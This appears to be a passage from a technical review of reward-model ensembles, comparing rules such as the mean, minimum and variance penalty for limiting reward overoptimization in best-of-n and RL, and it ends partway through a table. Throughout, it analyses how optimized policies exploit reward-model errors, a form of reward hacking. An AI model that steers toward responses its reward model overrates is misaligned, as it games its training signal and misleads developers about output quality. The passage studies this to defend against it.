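The optimistic rule beats the average member by 0.43 in every row, as the identity requires. In the first row, where both members badly overrate the response, that barely helps, while the entropic rule removes about two thirds of the loss. In the last row the entropic rule does worse than the average member, so it breaks the guarantee even under the loss used to justify it. The mean always keeps the guarantee because LINEX is convex in the score.

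If the truth is instead equally likely to be −1 or 1, as in the other role, the expected losses are 0.43 for the entropic rule, 0.54 for the mean and 0.95 for the optimistic rule.

The entropic rule has its own exact identity. It is the centroid combiner for the Bregman divergence with φ(r) = exp(−r/β), because the combiner averages φ′, which is a multiple of exp(−r/β). That divergence equals the LINEX loss multiplied by exp(−r/β), a factor that grows as the score falls. With β = 1 and a true quality of 0, the loss is 1.00 for a score of −1 and 0.26 for a score of 1. It is 41.2 at −3 and 0.80 at 3, and it never exceeds 1 for an overestimate. Adopting the entropic rule for this identity therefore means accepting a loss that penalizes overestimates only lightly, which is the opposite of what is needed to guard against overoptimization.

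Squared error gives the mean in both roles, so it doesn't show the difference between them. When the members are possible truths, Pfau's result implies that every Bregman divergence gives the ordinary mean of the scores, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, only Bregman divergences always do. So the losses with exact identities, applied directly to the scores, give no reason to score below the mean. LINEX can give a lower score because it is a Bregman divergence only after a change of variable. It equals the Itakura-Saito loss applied to exp(−score/β), and the entropic and optimistic rules take the arithmetic and harmonic means of those transformed scores.

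The case for caution therefore assumes that any member's score could be the true one and that overestimates matter more than underestimates. A developer can question both assumptions, and can test the first where true quality is known, for example with a gold reward model. If the truth behaves like one more draw from the same source as five members' scores, it should fall below all five for about one response in six. If it falls below all five much more often among the responses that best-of-n selects, the members' spread understates the risk, and a rule based on that spread is less cautious than it appears. Hahami and colleagues similarly say that the variance helps only if it tracks real uncertainty. To improve calibration, they suggest training with the Brier score on labels that record the annotator's confidence.

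### When a penalty overrules every member

Suppose two ensemble members score response A 10 and 2, and both score response B 1. A's mean is 6 and its variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the variance penalty lowers its score to 6 − 8 = −2. B has zero variance and keeps its score of 1, so the combined reward ranks B above A even though both members prefer A.

The table shows the combined scores under several rules for the first response and for another that one member scores 10 and four others score 2. In both cases, every member gives the competing response a 1, so its combined score is 1 under every rule. A score below 1 in the table means the rule has reversed a unanimous preference.

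| Rule | Scores 10, 2 | Scores 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 3.6 |
| Median | 6 | 2 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 |
| Entropic rule (β = 1) | 2.69 | 2.22 |
| Mean minus half a standard deviation | 4 | 2 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2 | 0.4 |
| Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) | −2 | −1.52 |

If every member scores one response above another, the first four rules (the mean, median, minimum and entropic score) keep that order. Under these rules, raising one member's score never lowers the combined score, and raising every member's score always raises it. The order holds even when the members' scores have different zero points.

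Economists have long known about this flaw in the variance penalty, because investors use the same formula to weigh expected return against risk. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example by Maccheroni and colleagues in which one investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 with equal probability. The second is never worse, but with λ = 1 the first scores 1.25 and the second 0.56.

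Once a member's score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), raising it further lowers the combined score, because the penalty grows by more than the mean does. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 1 point. If the members give 0, 2 and 4, changing the 4 to a 5 lowers the combined score from 0.67 to 0.22. Hahami and colleagues call this threshold β. A more cautious setting lowers it, so these reversals can happen at smaller disagreements.

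The variance penalty also has an adversary, which shows where the reversals come from. This adversary incurs a quadratic penalty instead of a KL divergence and, as Wang, Chen and colleagues explain, may use negative weights. For the scores 10 and 2, its best weights are −1.5 and 2.5. The weighted average is −10 and the quadratic penalty is 8, so the total is −2. The member that gave the response a 10 has a negative weight, so its high score counts against the response.

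Requiring weights of at least zero removes the reversals. In this example, the weights become 0 and 1, which raises the score to 2.5, above 1. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, describe the same repair as permission to throw away part of a high outcome before calculating the penalty. Here the rule cuts the 10 to 4, which leaves a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and a score of 2.5. The repaired rule still gives the same score to a response rated 10 and 2 as to one rated 4 and 2. Wang, Chen and colleagues fix this by requiring every weight to stay above a small positive minimum. If each member must keep at least a fifth of its equal share, the two responses score 3.12 and 2.52.

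Whether a penalty on the standard deviation keeps the guarantee depends on the size of the ensemble. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) works out which combinations of a mean and a measure of spread respect unanimous preferences. Translated from financial losses to scores, its condition implies that the penalty must never exceed the distance from the mean to the lowest score. A variance penalty violates this for any λ above zero, because the variance grows with the square of the spread. The standard deviation of m scores can be up to √(m − 1) times that distance, so subtracting κ standard deviations meets the condition only if κ is at most 1/√(m − 1). This limit is 1 for two members, 0.71 for three and 0.5 for five. Eisenstein and colleagues exceeded it by subtracting one standard deviation with five members.

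Reversing a unanimous preference isn't always a mistake. If two members score a response 10 and 2, they may disagree because it is unlike anything in their training data, and its true quality could be lower than either score. The variance penalty assumes a normal distribution, which allows for this. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, that distribution gives about an 11% chance that the true quality is below 1, and an exponential penalty for overestimates gives that chance a lot of weight. A developer who believes that disagreement means the whole ensemble may be wrong can therefore defend the reversal, though two scores are little evidence for the shape of a distribution. Someone who doesn't believe this can use the entropic rule or average only the few lowest scores, since both are cautious without reversing unanimous preferences.

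## Why does lower error not ensure a better choice of response?

Under squared error, the average-member guarantee holds for every response, so it still holds when optimization moves a policy towards responses unlike those in its reward models' training data. But it only compares the ensemble's loss with that of its average member, which can become very large. It also compares them on the same response, although an ensemble and its members often select different ones.

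Suppose the average member has a squared error of 100 on the 1% of responses that the ensemble scores highest, and 1 on the rest. Over the original policy's responses, its squared error averages about 2. Best-of-64 returns a response from that top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%, which raises the average to about 48. The ensemble's average squared error is still no higher than this, but a limit this high guarantees little. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the usual tests of reward models average over responses that best-of-n almost never returns.

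### An example with three responses

Selecting different responses can hurt even when the errors are modest. Here two members score three responses, and the ensemble uses their mean.

| Response | True quality | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Members' average squared error | Mean's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
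| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The squared error of the ensemble's mean score is never above the average of its members' squared errors, and over the three responses it is half as large (1.5 compared with 3). But choosing the response with the highest mean score gives C, which has a quality of 0. Using the first member's scores alone would give A, and using the second's would give B, both with a quality of 1. The ensemble's regret is therefore 1, while each member's is 0.

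Both members overrate C by 2 points. Averaging keeps this shared error but shrinks their individual errors, which happened to favour good responses. Taking the minimum score doesn't help either, because it gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0 and 2, and so picks C by a wider margin than averaging does. Log loss also improves despite the worse choice. When comparing A with C, the ensemble's loss is 0.97, while the members' losses average 1.22. With other scores, averaging would improve the choice, but no theorem about squared error or log loss can rule this example out.

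If both members scored C at 2.5, no model's choice would change. The ensemble's squared error on the response it picks would then be 6.25, compared with 4 for each member on its own pick. So even for squared error, the guarantee fails when we evaluate each model on the response it selects.

### Regret as a loss function

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) treats regret as a loss on predictions. If two responses differ in true quality by g, the regret is g when the predictions rank them in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. This is the ranking error multiplied by g, and it jumps where the predicted difference crosses zero. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) describes regret as typically nonconvex and possibly discontinuous, so Jensen's inequality gives no guarantee for it.

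Low error does ensure a good choice when the error is small for every response. If every score is within ε of the truth, the regret is at most 2ε, because the chosen response can be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε. The regret is usually smaller than that. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) shows that errors of size ε change a decision only near a tie, where the resulting regret is about ε. If the probability of such a near-tie is proportional to ε, average regret is proportional to ε².

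A model with a low average error can still make a bad choice, because it may be very wrong in a few places. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with one adjustable setting between 0 and 1. In one version, the outcome rises steadily to 1 at a setting of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a setting of 1. A straight line through the origin fits this with a mean squared error of only 0.0033. But the line is highest at a setting of 1, where it predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. The model has unlimited data, so retraining it would give the same line, and an ensemble of such models would also choose a setting of 1.

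For actual reward models, the evidence is mixed on whether higher accuracy leads to better results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark correlates strongly with results from best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that accuracy on the same benchmark poorly predicts which reward model trains the better policy, and that the correlation is negative. The effect of accuracy may depend on the optimization method. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

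### Selection favours overestimates

Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and a reward model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Although the model is unbiased, the response it scores highest is the one with the largest positive error, which averages 2.51. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calls this effect the optimizer's curse and credits it to Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006).

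If the responses differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as

√(V(1 − λ)) · M_n,

where V is the variance of the errors, λ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences in quality, and M_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With V = 1, λ = 0.5 and n = 100, the overestimate is 1.77. The selected response is also 1.77 points better than average, while the best of the 100 is 2.51 points better, so the average regret is 0.73.

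Overestimation and regret are therefore different problems. *Valuing Winners* (2026) observes that regret depends only on which option is chosen, not on its estimated value. Subtracting 1.77 from every score would correct the estimate on average without changing any choice.

A guarantee about choices is possible, but it requires access to true outcomes. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization*, follow whichever model predicts the highest payoff for its own preferred action. They first correct the models until their predictions are right on average in the cases where each model is followed. The ensemble's expected payoff is then at least as high as that of every corrected model, up to a small error term. This doesn't guarantee that the ensemble beats the original models.

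### Correlated errors and the number of candidates

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), connects the overestimate to the correlation between members. Suppose each member's error has mean 0 and variance σ² over the sampled responses, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

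σ²(1/m + (m − 1)ρ/m).

This variance equals σ² divided by m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which they call the effective number of members. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ² and the effective number is 1.67. Adding members cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

To bound the effect of selection, Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean error is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Then, for the best of n responses,

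average overestimate ≤ √(2v log n), and average regret ≤ 2√(2v log n).

Any constant that the members add to all scores for a prompt increases the overestimate but cancels from the regret.

For the first bound, let z_k be the mean error on response k. For any t > 0, the expected value of the largest z_k is at most 1/t times the log of the sum of the expected values of exp(t·z_k). The sub-Gaussian assumption limits this to (log n)/t + tv/2, and choosing t = √(2 log n / v) gives the bound. For the second bound, the winner scores at least as high as the truly best response, so the best response's true quality exceeds the winner's by at most the winner's error minus the best response's error. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest, and the first bound applies to both the largest error and the negative of the smallest.

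The table uses σ = 1 and n = 100, and sets v to the variance of the mean error, which is its value when errors are normal. The last column gives the average regret when quality is also normal with variance 1 and errors are independent of quality and across responses.

| Ensemble | Variance of mean error | Bound on overestimate | Bound on regret | Regret in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 3.03 | 6.07 | 0.73 |
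| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.35 | 4.70 | 0.53 |
| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1.36 | 2.71 | 0.22 |

The five correlated members reach the bounds that a single member has at 100 candidates only at about 2,150 candidates (100 to the power of 1.67). The regret bound is very loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 settings with normal errors, average regret never exceeded 12% of the bound.

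The theorem covers the mean and other fixed weightings, but not the minimum or the variance penalty. It also holds when a search uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, provided the errors keep the same mean and tail limits given the search history. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition, because it steers the policy towards responses that scored too highly before.

### Shared errors leave no trace in the scores

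To apply these bounds, we need to know the variance of the mean error, and the members' disagreement doesn't determine it. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, if the members share the same offset on each prompt, their disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores, averages σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m. With five members, the following cases all have an average disagreement of 0.4.

| Each member's error variance | Correlation | Disagreement | Variance of mean error |
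|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to the first, as the ambiguity identity requires. However, the remaining error can't be determined from disagreement alone.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no use of the scores alone can solve this. If a function h of the responses averages zero, adding it to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. In the three-response example, if h is −1, −1 and 2, the true qualities change from 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 0 and 2. C goes from the worst response to the best, and both members now score it correctly, but their scores and disagreement are the same as before. A loss computed only from disagreement, including the ambiguity of any Bregman divergence, therefore can't detect shared error.

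Detecting an error that all members share requires outside evidence about quality, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers. That evidence has its own errors. If a gold reward model's errors have variance 0.5 and are independent of the members' errors, they look exactly like an additional shared error, so a true variance of 0.6 for the mean error would appear as 1.1. With two sources of evidence whose errors are independent, a developer can measure the ensemble's errors against each source and calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels this noise. Two similar language models are unlikely to be independent enough for this.

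### Heavy-tailed errors

The bounds also depend on the sub-Gaussian assumption, which heavy-tailed errors violate. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if this probability shrinks like exp(−x^θ), the largest of n errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates multiplies (log n)^(1/θ) by about 1.4 for θ = 2, which covers normal errors, but by 4 for θ = 0.5, which is heavy-tailed.

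*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the true quality of accepted responses changes as a developer raises the minimum score for acceptance. Suppose errors are independent of quality. If their tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality returns to its level before selection, because extreme scores are nearly always due to extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty may not prevent high scores without better quality. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by making a few extremely high-scoring responses slightly more likely.

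When errors are heavy-tailed, the combination rule matters if members err independently. Suppose each of five members overrates a response by more than x points with probability 1/x² when x is large. When a sum of heavy-tailed errors is large, the cause is usually one extreme value, so the mean error exceeds x mainly when one member's error exceeds 5x. The minimum error exceeds x only if all five errors do, and the median error only if at least three do.

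| Score | Approximate chance of overrating by more than x | At x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1/x² | 1% |
| Mean of five | 1/(5x²) | 0.2% |
| Median of five | 10/x⁶ | 0.001% |
| Minimum of five | 1/x¹⁰ | 1 in 10 billion |

Averaging makes extreme overestimates rarer but leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, while taking the minimum makes the tail much thinner. The entropic rule does nearly as well, since its score can't exceed the minimum by more than β log m. The median removes most of the danger without being designed to score low. If members' underestimates are also heavy-tailed, taking the minimum lowers the scores of about 5% of responses by more than 10 points, including some good ones.

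A tail of 1/x¹⁰ is still heavy, so quality would eventually fall back under the minimum rule too, but perhaps only at an unrealistically large n. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, quality clearly fell when errors had tails between about 1/x^2.5 and 1/x⁶. The results were borderline at 1/x¹⁰, and quality was still rising at 1/x³⁰.

None of these rules protects against a heavy tail of errors that all members share. If one response in 1,000 has a feature that makes every member overrate it by more than 10 points, the mean, median, minimum and entropic score all overrate it by that much too. At least one such response appears in about 10% of best-of-100 samples and 63% of best-of-1,000 samples.

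It isn't clear that reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models on tens of thousands of random or generated texts and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of plots was ambiguous. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also say their assumption that errors are independent of quality seems false in practice.

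### Errors that favour bad responses

When errors depend on quality, even normally distributed errors can make selection harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent of quality. Suppose quality and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among the highest-scoring responses, expected quality then changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points for each extra point of score. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps this ratio positive. If errors vary more than quality, a strongly negative covariance can make the ratio negative, so that higher-scoring responses are worse on average.

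Averaging can make the choice worse when the members share an error that favours bad responses. Suppose quality has variance 1 and five members share an error with variance 2.5 and a covariance of −1.5 with quality. Each member also has an independent error with variance 1.5. A single member's score has a covariance of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 with quality and a variance of 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. Best-of-100 then returns a response that is 2.51 × 0.5/√2 = 0.89 points worse than average. Averaging the five members cuts the error variance from 4 to 2.8 and the score variance from 2 to 0.8, but the selected response is now 2.51 × 0.5/√0.8 = 1.40 points worse than average.

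Averaging an ensemble's scores removes the models' individual errors, which act as random noise, so the choice of response follows the score more closely. This improves the choice if higher scores still go with higher quality, but worsens it if they go with lower quality.

Any basic test would expose a reward model whose scores fall with quality over all responses. A reversal among only the highest scores is harder to notice. Gui and colleagues express the quality that best-of-n achieves as

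the integral of Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) over u from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average quality of responses that score higher than a fraction u of the others. More candidates can lower quality only if Q falls somewhere, and for large n only the top of the curve matters. In one set of simulations, they gave normal errors more variance on bad responses. Best-of-512 then sometimes did worse than a random choice, and in one failing case the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

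They also tested 13 trained reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. Using Nemotron-340B, a large reward model, to select from 32 candidate programs lowered the share of correct programs by 7.6 percentage points compared with generating just one.

### What squared error does guarantee

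A low squared error still limits how badly best-of-n can go wrong. Let ε² be a model's average squared error on the original policy's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the average squared error on the response it selects is at most nε², and the average absolute error is at most √(nε²). Averaging members' scores gives an ε² no higher than the members' average ε², so it can tighten this bound but not loosen it. But the bound rises with n. If quality ranges from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0004, the bound on the absolute error is 0.2 for 100 candidates and 1 for 2,500, which is useless because it covers the whole range.

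Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound on regret. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with quality between 0 and 1, it is

C/n + √(nε²).

C measures how rarely the original policy writes the responses we want. If those are a random selection from its best 1%, C is 100. More candidates make a good response more likely to be available, which lowers the first term, but they also expose more of the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues prove that regret does grow like √(nε²) in some cases. Afrin and Shihab's bound grows only like √(log n) because they limit the tails of the errors, while Huang and colleagues allow the errors to concentrate on a few rare responses.

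With the best choice of n, the bound is proportional to the cube root of Cε². If five members' errors average zero and have a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble cuts ε² by 40%, which lowers the bound by only about 16%.

Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious selection method, which gives no weight to responses below a threshold score and increases the weight linearly with the score above it. This limits how much likelier any response can become, however many candidates the policy writes. The method's regret bound is proportional to √(Cε²), which no method can improve on in general by more than a constant factor, and it doesn't get worse as n grows. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as they added candidates, while their method avoided the decline. It needs only one reward model because it limits the search instead of lowering scores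 on which ensemble members disagree, but a developer could also apply it to an ensemble's mean.

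## Which ways of combining rewards have worked in experiments?

In experiments, ensembles have usually beaten single reward models. The evidence is less settled on whether a cautious rule for combining rewards beats the plain mean. The first study of the question found that it did, a 2026 audit found no detectable difference, and another 2026 comparison found weak evidence that the mean did better.

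### Noisy labels and 12,500 candidates

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label comparisons on 46,000 prompts. They ran the experiment once with those labels intact and once with 25% of them reversed. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seed. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters generated the responses, and best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence.

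In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models and correct labels, the mean, the minimum rule and the variance penalty all finished about 30% above the average gold score of a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. In that condition, the gold score under the mean rose and then fell as n increased, while under the minimum rule and the variance penalty it didn't fall at any n tested. With correct labels, no ensemble overoptimized, and they found it hard to produce overoptimization by best-of-n at all. Their evidence for preferring the two cautious rules to the mean in best-of-n therefore comes from the noisy condition.

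Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a reward score, which depend on where the score's zero point is set. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the ensemble's final response had a higher gold score than the single reward model's. All comparisons used noisy labels.

| Method and size of reward models | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million parameters | 57.7 | 61.3 |
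| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

By this measure, the cautious rules added at most 3.6 points in best-of-n and 7 or 8 in reinforcement learning. The minimum rule did about as well as the variance penalty where both figures are available (58.3 for best-of-n with 44 million parameters, 57.9 for reinforcement learning with 7 million). At 44 million parameters, the mean won nearly as many prompts as the cautious rules even though its average gold score was falling. One possible explanation is that its failures were few but large, since narrow and large losses count equally toward a win rate.

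Every rule worked less well with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 for the same effect, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final score. With noisy labels, the mean did best with a penalty of 0.1.

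When the policy trained on the mean of noisy reward models, the variance of their scores on its responses grew about 2.5-fold, but with the variance penalty it grew by only 20%. So the policy trained on the mean drifted towards responses that the models disagreed about, and the penalty largely prevented this. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained with the variance penalty still overoptimized somewhat. Since disagreement had hardly risen, this probably came from errors that the models shared.

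Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and about as well as ensembles of five. A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict whether it would be safe to optimize. Of the five models trained on correct labels, optimizing the one with the highest loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while optimizing others with lower losses did.

The gold score can miss factual errors, as the answers to one sample question show. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport but then kept repeating that it was a major hub for several airlines. The two policies trained with the cautious rules avoided the repetition, but one put the same airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles away.

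### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining rewards on grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. They tested all 31 possible panels of five existing reward models, from single models to the full five. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem. They used 200 problems to fit and calibrate the rules and another 120 to test them.

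The table shows how often each rule picked a correct answer from the 32 candidates when using all five reward models. The counts are calculated from the published shares. Covariance weighting gives less weight to models with large or overlapping errors. CARE, a published method, tries to estimate and remove the errors that judges share.

| Rule | Correct picks out of 120 | Share, with 95% interval |
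|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 | 7.5% (3.3 to 12.5) |
| CARE | 11 | 9.2% (4.2 to 14.2) |
| Mean | 12 | 10.0% (5.0 to 15.8) |
| Minimum | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |
| Penalty on disagreement | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |
| Covariance weighting | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |

The cautious rules beat the mean by one problem out of 120, or 0.8 points. Afrin and Shihab's problem-by-problem comparison gave an interval of −1.7 to 4.2 points for this difference, so the data are compatible with a small loss from caution or a useful gain. The language model solved about 3% of the problems per attempt, which left the rules few correct candidates to choose from. Only 44 problems had a correct candidate, so no rule could have solved more than 44. The audit covered one task and one weak generator, and its results don't establish whether the rules differ or are equally good.

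Using an ensemble had a clearer benefit. Averaged over the possible panels, five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did (0.3 to 5.8). They also reduced the overestimate of the selected answer by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139), where a correct answer counts as 1. Afrin and Shihab measured the overestimate relative to the average candidate, so a rule gained nothing by lowering every score equally. By this measure, only covariance weighting did no worse than the mean. Developers adopt the minimum rule and the penalty on disagreement to avoid overestimates, but both rules overestimated the selected answer, relative to the other candidates, more than the mean did.

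An earlier round of the same work treated another reward model as the ground truth. Going from one reward model to four lowered the overestimate from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four models came from three different families, but their errors were so correlated that they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. If all four have errors of equal variance, that corresponds to an average correlation of slightly more than 0.5. Each result comes from only one panel of models, so some of the improvement may be due to which models were added rather than how many.

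Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a numerical guarantee for the mathematics task. With 80 calibration problems, the guarantee was too loose to exclude anything, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs of checked answers.

### Cheaper ensembles

Running several reward models takes a lot of computation. In *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), four reward models took four times as long as one to score a batch of responses. Researchers have tried two ways to reduce this computation.

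The members of an ensemble can share most of their network. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tests members that share a language model and differ only in their final layer, or head, which turns the model's features into a score. Policies with 1.3 billion parameters were trained by reinforcement learning on the score from one reward model, the minimum score from three separate models, or the minimum score from three heads. With one reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. Using three heads avoided most of the fall, and the final gold score was close to that with three full models. The three heads took one epoch of training, while each full model took three.

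This design favours the minimum rule over averaging. Each head computes a weighted sum of the same features, so the mean of three heads is also a weighted sum, with the averaged weights. An ordinary reward model with those weights would give exactly the same scores. The minimum of three weighted sums is not a weighted sum, so it can give scores that no single head could.

However, the heads can disagree only about how to weigh the shared network's features. If the network represents a bad response the same way as a good one, each head gives both the same score. In earlier work on summarization by Gleave and Irving, disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to their errors. Ahmed and colleagues mention this work and suggest that they got a better result because the questions in their data were more varied.

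Fu and Xue instead merge the members before using them. They copy parts of a language model into eight "experts", train these together on human preferences, and then average the experts' weights into a single network. This network scores responses as fast as an ordinary reward model, but training takes about twice as long. To compare it with ensembles of four reward models that differed by seed, they trained a policy with 1.1 billion parameters on each and used a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to compare the policies' responses.

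| Opponent of the merged model | Merged model wins | Ties | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

These figures are for the best-performing version, which used six of its specialized experts at a time during training. Its gold score still peaked and then declined, so it didn't eliminate overoptimization.

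Fu and Xue's results suggest that the mean was the best of the three combination rules and the minimum the worst, the reverse of what Coste and colleagues found in reinforcement learning. The merged model beat the mean by 4.4 points, the variance penalty by 10.2 and the minimum by 16.8. With four experts active in training, it lost to the mean by 5.3 points but beat the variance penalty by 6.9 and the minimum by 17.4. This evidence is indirect, because Fu and Xue didn't compare the ensembles with each other, and most individual comparisons were ties. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum did worse than the alternatives.

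### Scaling the KL penalty by disagreement

Disagreement can also determine how far the policy moves, instead of changing the score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, reward the policy with the members' mean score and multiply the KL penalty on each response by the members' variance, s². The policy then maximizes

average of r̄ − τ · average of s² log(π/π₀).

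Setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy for a prompt:

log(π/π₀) = (r̄ − τs² − μ) / (τs²),

where μ is the same for every response and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response becomes more likely only if r̄ − τs² is above μ, so this is the variance penalty in another form, with λ = τ. The denominator adds a second kind of caution, because it reduces the change for responses with a high variance. With τ = 1 and μ = 1, a response with a mean score of 4 becomes 7.4 times as likely if its variance is 1 and 1.6 times as likely if its variance is 2. If its variance is 4, it becomes less likely than before.

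(Banerjee and colleagues state a simpler solution that multiplies π₀ by exp(r̄/(τs²)) and rescales. That version leaves out μ, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt would change the policy, although it doesn't change the objective. Their experiments optimize the objective directly and don't depend on the formula.)

One experiment used ten reward models that differed only by seed to train GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 times with the scaled one. A larger reward model's scores served as the true reward. The average true reward was 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the scaled one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of runs that ended up worse than the original model fell from 29% to 5%. Most experiments report only the average of a few runs,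 which would not have shown this effect. For a developer who trains once, a lower risk of a bad run may matter more than a slightly higher average.

A further experiment repeated the test with two larger policies and with language models as judges in place of the ensemble. Each judge gave a range of scores, the policy's reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score. The share of bad runs fell in all six combinations, with the largest drop from 36% to 7% and the smallest from 48% to 41%. These tests are easier than real conditions because the errors are designed to average zero for every response, so there is no shared error to exploit.

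### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

An uncertainty penalty doesn't need an ensemble. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate how unfamiliar a response is to a single reward model. They train a second, small network on typical responses from the policy to predict the reward model's internal features. Its error is small for responses like those and large for unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of the squared error from the reward model's score.

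The test used best-of-n up to n = 512, with a language model of 3 billion parameters and answers that a program could check. The second network was trained only on responses to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
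|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
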